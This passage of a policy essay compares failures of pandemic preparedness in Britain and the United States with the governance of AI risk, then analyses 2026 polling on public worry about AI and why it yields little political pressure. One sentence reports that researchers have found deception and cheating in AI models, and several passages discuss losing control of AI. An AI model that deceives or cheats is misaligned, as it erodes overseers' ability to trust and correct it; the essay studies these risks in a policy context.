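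Some of that advantage came from wealth. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 59 countries, better scores in the index's 2021 edition went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when rich countries were compared only with one another. The experts of 2019 were right that the world was unready, but they were much worse at predicting which countries would cope. They could count laboratories and plans but could not know in advance whether a head of government would use them in time.

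### Britain's and America's rehearsals

Both top-ranked governments had also produced their own warnings. In October 2016 British officials spent three days rehearsing a severe influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. They concluded that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", according to Peters's *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector*. Ministers did not publish the findings until October 2020. The public inquiry into the pandemic later heard that they had also kept the lessons from local councils, which would have to run much of any response. When COVID-19 arrived, officials had fully carried out only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations.

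The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) devoted its first report to this period. After gathering more than 200 witness statements and questioning 68 witnesses (NHS Providers, 2024), its chair, Baroness Hallett, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's 2011 strategy was for influenza and assumed that the disease would spread whatever officials did, so it focused much more on coping with casualties than on stopping transmission. The 2017 National Risk Register treated pandemic flu as one of the gravest dangers facing the country, but estimated that any other new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people.

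Officials had also rehearsed for a coronavirus. In February 2016, an exercise called Alice took them through the arrival of MERS, and they discussed quarantine and contact tracing, but hardly any of this reached the main plan. Hallett also found that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific advice and rarely challenged it, and that the government had moved staff off pandemic work to plan for a no-deal Brexit. Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, said she regretted the reliance on a flu plan (Civil Service World, *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*). Britain had accepted the general warning about pandemics, but it planned for the most familiar kind and then treated the matter as settled.

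American officials ran their own exercise, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza strain home from China, and it infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Federal agencies could not agree on who was in charge, states were unsure when to close schools, and the country could not make enough masks and other protective equipment. The health department described these problems in an October draft report marked "not to be disclosed". The public learned of it from *The New York Times* in March 2020, when hospitals were already running short of masks.

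The secrecy protected ministers and officials, because journalists and opposition politicians could not ask why the government had not carried out recommendations they did not know existed. Hallett's remedies are aimed partly at this secrecy. She asked for a UK-wide exercise at least every three years, for governments to publish the findings within three months and an action plan within six, and for an independent statutory body to oversee preparedness.

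### Why successful prevention goes unrewarded

Even without secrecy, prevention is hard to defend politically, because the public can't see a disaster that was prevented, and the minister who prevented it looks as wasteful as one who prepared for a disaster that never came. In 2009 the French government ordered 94 million doses of vaccine against a new swine flu and held a stockpile of about a billion surgical masks. The flu turned out to be mild, only about 6 million people were vaccinated, and critics mocked the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for wasting public money. Her successors let the stockpile run down, and by March 2020 it held fewer than 150 million surgical masks.

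*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties with the damage from natural disasters there, and with federal spending in the three years before each vote. It separated spending on relief after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and hurricane planning. On average, the federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

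Their basic model is:

incumbent party's vote share = b₁ × damage + b₂ × relief + b₃ × preparedness + b₄ × its previous vote share + county effect + year effect

The county effect accounts for lasting differences between places, such as lying on a flood plain, and the year effect accounts for national swings. Spending enters as the natural logarithm of one plus dollars per person. In the fuller version of the model, b₂, the coefficient on relief spending, was 0.454. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person would therefore gain the president's party 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points. One extra vote costs an estimated $27,000 in relief. The coefficient on preparedness spending, b₃, was −0.136, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so there was no clear evidence that this spending affected votes.

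Yet preparedness was a much better use of money. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the following cycle by about 0.105%, or $49.4 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37. Because flood defences last longer than four years, the total saving is larger. Healy and Malhotra put it at about $15 per dollar, allowing for 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear. This is an average over projects that the government chose to fund, presumably the most urgent ones, so the next dollar would probably save less, but it would have to save far less to justify a ratio of 16 to 1.

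Healy and Malhotra also tested several explanations for why voters ignore preparedness spending. Uncertainty about which president deserved credit was probably not the reason, because voters ignored even projects that began and ended within one presidential term. They also ignored very large projects. Voters rewarded relief spending when it was paid to individuals, but not when it went to public work such as clearing debris. Preparedness is nearly always public spending, such as building a levee, which protects everyone behind it without giving any of them money.

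Healy and Malhotra concluded that "voters seem interested only in the cure". Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) disagree in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021, and 69% said government should put prevention before relief, while 20% said the reverse. Clear majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. The survey also described governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending on relief. A follow-up survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less on people's minds, found the same priorities.

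People may give survey answers that make them look good, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures devoted to disaster preparedness to voters at general elections. Voters passed 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums. The sample is small, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the public cares only about relief.

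The two studies can be reconciled. Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had spent, and voters in a referendum are likewise told what they are paying for. In an ordinary election, few people know whether the president has strengthened a levee, so they can want prevention and still fail to reward it. Politicians may then wrongly conclude that voters don't care about prevention. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research finding that state legislators typically believe the public cares more about relief.

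One American programme suggests that voters may reward preparedness when they notice it. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities preparedness grants of $500,000 or $1 million each, and deliberately involved local businesses and community leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those communities in 2000, relative to 1996, than elsewhere. They call this result only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck near Seattle and the programme got credit for limiting the damage.

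This evidence suggests that voters fail to reward prevention mainly because they do not know about it, rather than because they do not care. Outsiders can therefore help by telling voters what officials have and have not done, without having to change what voters want.

### Panic, then neglect

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board warned in 2019 of a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which money and attention surge after a disaster and fall away before reforms take hold. Healy and Malhotra describe several rounds of this cycle in New Orleans. After a hurricane in 1965, engineers planned new flood defences that were due to be finished in 1978. The date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the defences were still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008,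 only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The questions differed somewhat, but not enough to explain such a large drop.

Governments and other donors also left much of pandemic preparedness unfunded, even soon after so many deaths from COVID-19. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed a $65 billion programme, spread over seven to ten years, to develop vaccines, tests and treatments much faster. Congress never funded it. In March 2022 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which pays for vaccines against future epidemics, asked donors for $3.5 billion and raised about $1.5 billion. The World Bank and the WHO estimated that poorer countries needed about $10 billion more a year in foreign funding to prepare for pandemics. The Pandemic Fund, which governments created in 2022 to help fill that gap, began with about $2 billion in total.

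Under Trump, the United States went further than neglect. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, although mRNA was the technology behind the fastest COVID-19 vaccines. The country left the WHO in January 2026. People who distrusted the pandemic response made these decisions deliberately, so the idea of a cycle in which budgets shrink as voters forget a disaster doesn't quite cover them. Budgets can also shrink because voters remember the lockdowns and resent them.

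Seven years after the first COVID-19 cases, the WHO's Pandemic Agreement is still not in force. Member states adopted the treaty in May 2025 after more than three years of talks, with 124 votes in favour, none against and 11 abstentions. It would give the WHO a share of vaccines, tests and medicines during a pandemic in return for the rapid sharing of samples of dangerous pathogens. But states left the details of that exchange to an annex, which negotiators were supposed to finish by May 2026. No country can sign the treaty until member states adopt the annex, and it takes effect only after 60 countries have ratified it.

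Some reforms have lasted. Amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect in September 2025, although the United States rejected them. Britain held its largest pandemic exercise in the autumn of 2025. In June 2025, the UK Government (2025) reported its progress on each of Hallett's recommendations. It has promised to use a public dashboard to track the 19 recommendations in her second report, published in November 2025 (UK Government). This is a modest step, but it would let the public see which recommendations are being neglected, which they could not do after Cygnus.

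South Korea did better than any of these. An outbreak of MERS killed 38 people there in 2015, and the government was blamed for a slow and secretive response. The government then changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and it strengthened its disease control agency. It contained another MERS case in 2018, and on 4 February 2020, when the country had fewer than 20 known cases of COVID-19, it approved a private company's test for the disease. A disaster can evidently produce lasting reform, but whether an AI accident would do so depends on many things besides its size.

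### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Early in the pandemic, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, compared COVID-19 with AI in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). In a "slow takeoff", AI transforms the world over years rather than suddenly. By the definition she used, the world economy would double within four years before it first doubled within one. Many people find this reassuring because society would have time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna pointed out that institutions had all these advantages with COVID-19 and most wasted them.

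Governments had learned from SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but those lessons did not fit COVID-19, which could spread from people without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing while the disease spread in China, but most did not use that time. As late as March 2020, people were still dismissing it as no worse than flu. She noted that they seemed prudent, while those who wanted early action seemed to be panicking. She concluded that unless institutions improved, a slow AI takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

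Several readers disagreed. One argued that most governments had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI, where they would probably have years. This reader also thought AI's problems would be less novel, because the causes of misalignment should look much the same in weak systems as in strong ones, so researchers could study them in advance. A pandemic's effects on supply chains and schools are harder to foresee. Others replied that the mask shortage had been entirely foreseeable and governments had failed anyway. The first reader conceded this, but still thought AI would leave more time.

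That argument was reasonable in 2020 but looks weaker now. If Amodei is roughly right about how soon a misaligned swarm could do great harm, the time to respond is closer to what a pandemic allows than to what an ordinary technology allows. The critic's point still holds if that harm is a decade further away than he thinks. The claim that weak systems reveal the problems of strong ones has held up better, since researchers have found deception and cheating in models that were not yet very dangerous.

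Delay is so harmful in both cases because the growth is by doubling. In March 2020 British infections were doubling every three or four days, so a week's delay meant roughly four times as many. Hallett's second report cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, nearly half the total, although some scientists dispute the model. AI has been improving more slowly than a virus spreads, but legislating also takes longer than ordering a lockdown. METR found in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI systems could complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would double almost six times in the 40 months between the pause letter and the European Commission's power to enforce its rules, though that doesn't mean the danger would double as often. An epidemic eventually runs out of people to infect,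 but nobody knows where AI's limit is.

Governments or their agencies asked experts to assess the dangers described in both *A World at Risk* and the International AI Safety Report. But *A World at Risk* could cite the 1918 influenza and 1,483 epidemic events that the WHO had tracked between 2011 and 2018, while there is no such record of losing control of AI. Governments therefore have a better excuse for hesitating over AI than they had over pandemics, which makes expert reports alone less likely to persuade them to act.

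People also remember *A World at Risk* because a pandemic followed. In 1976, US officials feared a repeat of the 1918 flu and vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Several hundred of them developed a paralysing illness linked to the vaccine. Anyone who draws lessons only from warnings that came true will conclude that governments should heed every warning. COVID-19 is therefore no evidence that the warnings about AI are correct, but it does show that government inaction does not mean the danger is small.

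The failure of the 2019 rankings matters for AI policy because California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both rely heavily on companies' written plans for managing catastrophic risk. Britain and the United States had plenty of pandemic plans before their failures on COVID-19. Plans are more useful when outsiders test them and publish the results, which is a reason to prefer independent evaluators to company documents. It is also a reason to worry about the White House's unpublished testing framework, since the Cygnus and Crimson Contagion exercises achieved so little while their findings were kept secret.

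Another difference is that AI companies and their investors earn money from the systems that may be dangerous, and some of them fought SB 1047. Nobody sells viruses, and although airlines and restaurants lobbied against some COVID-19 restrictions, no industry had opposed stockpiling masks in 2015. The closest parallel to AI development in biology is "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make pathogens more infectious or deadly to study them. In a later comment on her post, Krakovna noted that even the possibility that COVID-19 came from a laboratory had led to no significant new attempt to ban this research. Trump restricted federal funding for it only in May 2025. If governments would not spend two dollars a person when hardly anyone objected, they are unlikely to impose costly limits on a rich industry without pressure from somebody else. Several leading AI companies now say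 they want some limits, which had no equivalent in the pandemic case and could make limits easier to pass.

The difference between AI and pandemics that most favours prevention is that people can choose to stop AI development. A new virus can jump from an animal to a person in any of thousands of places, and governments can only try to catch it early. A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, using scarce chips in enormous data centres, and officials know where most of these centres are. But unlike a virus, AI offers benefits that people want. Stopping it would mean giving up medicines and economic growth, and perhaps a lead over China. The pandemic evidence is therefore of little use in judging a pause. It is more relevant to inexpensive precautions such as audits and incident reporting, which resemble the measures that governments neglected before 2020.

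Governments could also make up for some of that neglect afterwards. A president who ignores the levees can still send relief cheques after the flood, and countries that had not prepared for COVID-19 could still buy vaccines, which scientists developed within a year. If people permanently lost control of AI, governments might have no later chance to spend money on a remedy.

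## Why does public concern about AI not become political pressure?

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them, but only about one in a hundred names technology as the country's most important problem. Political scientists use "salience" to mean how much an issue affects people's votes and attention, as distinct from their opinion of it. Someone may sincerely believe that AI is dangerous but care more about the price of food and never choose a candidate because of AI. News stories about polls often conflate concern with salience, although only votes can remove a politician from office.

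### How many people are worried?

Pollsters at AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, just after Altman and Amodei spoke at the Security Council. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

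Quinnipiac University's pollsters asked a national sample of adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which gives the 73% in the headlines. The wording makes agreement easy, because somebody who puts the chance at one in a hundred can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about something that could "potentially" happen. Far fewer people expect extinction. The Argument, a US magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

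Large majorities also support restrictions. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Asked about pace, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The question about standards included a drawback, slower development, but it would fall on the companies rather than the respondents.

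The September headlines alone probably don't explain these results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, four of them from before the September warnings. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel.

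| Survey in 2026 | Adults | Subject of the question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | AI's effect on daily life | 55% more harm than good | 34% more good than harm |
| Bentley University and Gallup, May | 3,270 | AI's overall effect | Nearly 40% more harm than good | 9% more good than harm |
| Pew, June | 3,488 | Growing use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
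| Annenberg, June–July | 1,320 | AI's effect on the country over ten years | 42% negative | 17% positive |
| Ipsos, October | 2,545 | AI's effect on society | 17% extremely bad | 2% extremely good |

The Ipsos row shows only the two strongest answers. Wording affects the results, since Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. The negative answer still beat the positive one every time. But concern isn't always a firm opinion. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, that AI is not at the front of most people's minds, and that around a fifth of respondents choose "not sure" on some questions when it is offered. Polls without that option probably record some opinions that people formed during the interview.

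### Has concern about loss of control halved?

The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of AI's risks, reportedly found that concern about loss of control had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. It is unclear where these percentages come from, and they show a trend only if pollsters asked the same question of similar samples both times. If the decline is real, the public was losing interest while experts were becoming more vocal.

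Surveys that have repeated a question show no such collapse. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 52% in 2023. Its later surveys found 51%, 50% and, in June 2026, 52%. Pew's question is about AI in daily life, so it could miss a change in views about loss of control. YouGov's question about AI ending humanity is closer to that issue. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

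Public concern may have dipped by a smaller amount. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that attitudes in the Bentley-Gallup survey improved for two years before 2026, when the share who thought AI did more harm than good jumped from 31% to nearly 40%. A survey taken at the bottom of that dip would have found somewhat less concern, but the level would hardly have halved.

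A different way of counting could produce the whole fall. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned about human survival, but only 38% were very concerned. Comparing the first figure from one year with the second from another would show concern halving even if nobody had changed their mind. Making people choose between worries can also lower the figure. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Differences like these might explain the Seismic figures, but that is a guess without the original questions. The figures are not good evidence that people have stopped worrying about loss of control.

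### Where does AI rank among other problems?

Every month Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", without giving them a list of answers. In September 2026, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*, 2026). "Advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI, got 1%, and no more than that in any month since March. Gallup may have counted answers like "AI taking our jobs" under unemployment, but that category also got only 1%. Interviewing began on 1 September, before Amodei's essay, so this poll may have missed much of the effect of the warnings that followed.

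Voters had priorities other than AI as the midterm elections approached. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest among voters' concerns in late October. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that inflation, which had already been the top issue for four years, had become even more important.

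The Argument's poll is more informative about extinction because the same people answered questions about both the danger and their priorities. Only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, although 27% thought extinction likely. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought it likely and made AI a priority. That figure, which rounding could move by a point, is roughly the share of voters politicians would have to fear on this subject. Most of the voters who made AI a priority must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

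An issue can matter politically even when it ranks low in polls. Abortion and the environment also got 1% each in Gallup's September table, and both have well-organised campaigners whom politicians take seriously. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political polling, compares AI with abortion before 2022. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. One in a hundred voters can decide a close race if they base their vote on the issue and candidates know it.

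### Do people vote on it?

Americans worried about AI would have had trouble choosing a party on that issue in November. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65% of respondents, and majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist quoted in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, saw "real potential rewards to either party" if it could convince the public that it had the right approach.

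Democrats are better placed to adopt the issue. They are now more worried about AI than Republicans, whereas in 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally worried. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a wider gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. If Democrats adopt the issue, worried voters will have somebody to vote for, but Republican voters may come to see it as a Democratic cause. That would make it harder to pass a federal law that Trump opposed, which would need many Republican votes.

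British data suggest that worry about AI may already be linked to changes in how people vote. *UK Compass*, a study by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, draws on a December 2025 survey with an effective sample of 2,774 adults. Only about 44% of 2024 Labour voters would vote Labour again, and those leaving were markedly more concerned about AI than those staying. Supporters of regulation were also more likely than its opponents to vote and to be politically active.

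But people who think the government is failing may worry more about everything, including AI, and would have left Labour anyway. The researchers say that worry about AI was not the only cause. To show that it changed votes, they would need to compare voters who felt the same about prices, immigration and the health service, and find that those more worried about AI were more likely to leave Labour.

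Few people protest either. After Amodei's September essay, the campaign group PauseAI held a demonstration in Berlin, which Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026) called one of the first of its kind in Germany. Benjamin Schmidt, a campaigner who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics, told the newspaper he used to assume that nobody would be foolish enough to build a superintelligent computer they could not control, and that if somebody did, other people would deal with it.

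### Why do worried people do so little?

Schmidt's old assumption is easier to hold if nobody else seems alarmed. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold a view but believe that few others do. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues measured it for climate policy in 2022. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported major measures, but on average people guessed that only 37–43% did. People who underestimate support in this way have less reason to speak up, and their silence helps lead others to make the same mistake.

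Pluralistic ignorance may well affect concern about AI too, since human extinction is an awkward subject to raise at work. But the idea is borrowed from climate research, and researchers do not seem to have run the same test for AI, which would mean asking people both how worried they are and how worried they think others are.

Another possibility is that people have not heard the arguments properly. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at a public event at Harvard. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and took questions. About 180 people came, and 89 filled in the same survey before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose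 from 50% to 70% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

The median exaggerates the change, because people chose among seven ranges and a few of them moving up one range could shift the median by 20 points. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four of the 89 people did not change their answer at all. Newcomers changed most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt they ought to look persuaded, even though their answers were anonymous.

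The event is decent evidence that newcomers become more worried when they hear the case for an hour, at least while they are still in the room, but it doesn't show that worried people then act. Kestin and Soares did not ask attendees whether they would contact a politician or join a group, or what they thought their neighbours believed. Before the event, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so if those people were politically inactive, it wasn't because they disagreed with the cause.

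Some people may think action is pointless. In *UK Compass*, 85% of British adults wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, but 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, and 48% had no trust in that ability at all. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), half of the 3,513 people surveyed felt that decisions about AI did not represent their views. In the United States, the 39% who trust neither party on AI may also think action is pointless.

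Distrust doesn't have to make people passive. Chioma, a policy researcher in one of the British focus groups, argued that only government can make rules, so people must demand that it become capable of making them. Giving up on rules because you have given up on government, Chioma said, "would be surrender". *UK Compass* found that worried voters who still trusted the state to act tended to leave Labour for the Greens, while those who did not tended to choose Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Both groups still chose a party, which people who thought politics completely futile would not have done. None of these surveys asked people whether they thought their own vote or protest could affect AI policy, so the evidence that people think acting is futile is indirect.

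There is better evidence that people care more about harms they can see. A Quinnipiac University poll found in March 2026 that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. But only 30% of employed adults were concerned that it could make their own job obsolete, according to eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*. Respondents in The Argument's poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but did not oppose one in software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain's team describes as the two already most exposed to AI. Data centres, which are built in particular towns and approved by officials whom neighbours can name, were the AI issue that became prominent in major races before the midterms, as Ortutay and Sanders report.

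AI has already harmed people. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 67% of British respondents had encountered some form of AI-related harm at least a few times, most often false information, financial fraud or deepfakes. But receiving a fake video is nothing like experiencing a loss of control over AI, and people who receive one may conclude that AI is a nuisance they can live with. Voters who lost their jobs to AI would have a more obvious reason to organise, though perhaps over jobs rather than extinction.

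People also hope to gain from AI. An essay in the winter 2025 issue of New Humanist suggested that the promised benefits partly explain why superintelligence has inspired so little protest compared with nuclear weapons or climate change. It is hard to rally people against a technology that might cure a relative's cancer. Hope for such benefits probably explains the lack of support for stopping AI better than it explains inaction on safety rules, which would leave most of the benefits in place.

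### Do people discount warnings from AI companies?

The best-known people warning about AI in 2026 also sell it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% of Americans said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% said not much, and 3% said a lot. Only 27% of respondents to the Bentley-Gallup survey trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. In Britain, 68% of adults in *UK Compass* thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations.

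ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story by Garance Burke published on 27 September, looked at what the two companies stood to gain from their warnings. Both wanted to influence politics before the midterms and were preparing to sell shares to the public. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told Burke the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought talk of unproven threats was more comfortable for Silicon Valley because it drew attention away from data centres, surveillance and the use of AI to kill people in war. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, attacked the warnings as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

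Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. That makes it less likely that the company invented its concern for the share sale, though a company can also support regulation for years out of self-interest. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to OpenAI's recent pause in training, which is the more persuasive answer.

In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement against Anthropic. Amodei had signed the center's earlier one-sentence statement in 2023. The signers of the new one called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner, and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed, as did some people who want AI to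 develop faster. Amodei still defended carrying on by arguing that authoritarian states could otherwise get ahead. Readers who accept that argument can believe that Anthropic is both sincere and racing, but others will probably see its warnings as advertising.

It is less clear that the public discounts the danger because it distrusts the people describing it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents in a poll soon after Amodei's essay saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome, and YouGov described concern as rising quickly the following week. But Quinnipiac found that the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life was almost the same in September (53%) as in March (55%). The break-ins over the summer could also have raised concern, so these polls cannot isolate the effect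 of the executives' warnings. An experiment that gave people the same warning from different speakers could do so.

In Quinnipiac's poll, most Americans were concerned about human survival, most distrusted AI executives, and most wanted independent safety standards. These answers are consistent with believing the warnings and distrusting the companies. But that distrust makes it hard for the companies to recruit people to a political campaign. Someone who believes Altman about the danger may still be unwilling to back the rules he proposes, and opponents of regulation can point to the share sales whenever he speaks.

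## Why do politicians who accept the warnings still not act?

Leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed Finland's call for mandatory testing in September 2026, so disbelief can't fully explain why there are so few binding laws. Politicians can accept that AI might cause a catastrophe and still expect acting to hurt them politically. Companies fight new rules and may invest elsewhere, opponents bring up competition with China, and voters rarely notice when a disaster is prevented. Public campaigning could weaken some of these pressures much more than others.

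### Why a few companies can out-organise millions of people

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little, even when the large group has more to gain in total. People who will benefit from a law whether or not they help pass it are tempted to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding.

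Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $1 billion each and benefit 250 million adults by $40 each. The public would gain $10 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion, so the rule is worth having. Now suppose a $50 million lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points. That would save each company $100 million on average, so one company would pay for the whole campaign alone. A citizen who spent two evenings phoning legislators might raise the rule's chances by one in a million, which is worth 0.004 cents to that citizen. If every adult gave a dollar, the public could outspend the company five to one, but each adult is slightly better off keeping the dollar.

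Each person has far more at stake if the rule prevents deaths, but free riding remains a problem. When US agencies assess a regulation, they value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so cutting everyone's risk of dying by one in a thousand is worth about $13,000 per person. With a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference, a selfish caller gains an average of 1.3 cents from the two evenings. A caller who cares equally about strangers counts the benefit to everyone, which is $3.25 trillion, and a millionth of that is $3.25 million. Olson recognised that his theory suited groups with economic aims better than charitable ones, and many people do join environmental and civil rights groups.

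Olson thought large groups survive mostly by offering members something outsiders don't get, such as legal help from a trade union. AI campaigners can offer little of this kind except company and a sense of purpose. That is a reason to expect far fewer activists than worried people, though not necessarily none.

### Does public opinion change policy?

If Olson is right, policy should follow organised groups more closely than it follows the public. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether Americans favoured a particular change in national policy. For each one they estimated support among people on middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income, recorded which powerful interest groups were for or against, and checked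 whether the government made the change within four years. Their model was:

chance of adoption = a + b₁ × middle-income support + b₂ × affluent support + b₃ × interest-group support

Gilens and Page measured support for policy changes among middle-income citizens, the affluent and interest groups, each on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used middle-income support alone to predict policy, its coefficient was 0.64, so policy appeared to follow the average voter. When they included all three, it fell to 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the coefficients for the affluent and for interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. They concluded that average citizens usually get what they want only when richer people or organised groups want it too. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time.

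Critics replied that average and affluent Americans mostly want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent side won 53% of the time. When two groups' opinions are so similar, a regression cannot reliably separate their influence, so the coefficient of 0.03 doesn't show that ordinary voters are powerless. But Gilens had earlier found that policy followed the affluent when the groups differed by more than ten percentage points. The criticism also doesn't much affect the result for interest groups, which is the one most relevant to Olson.

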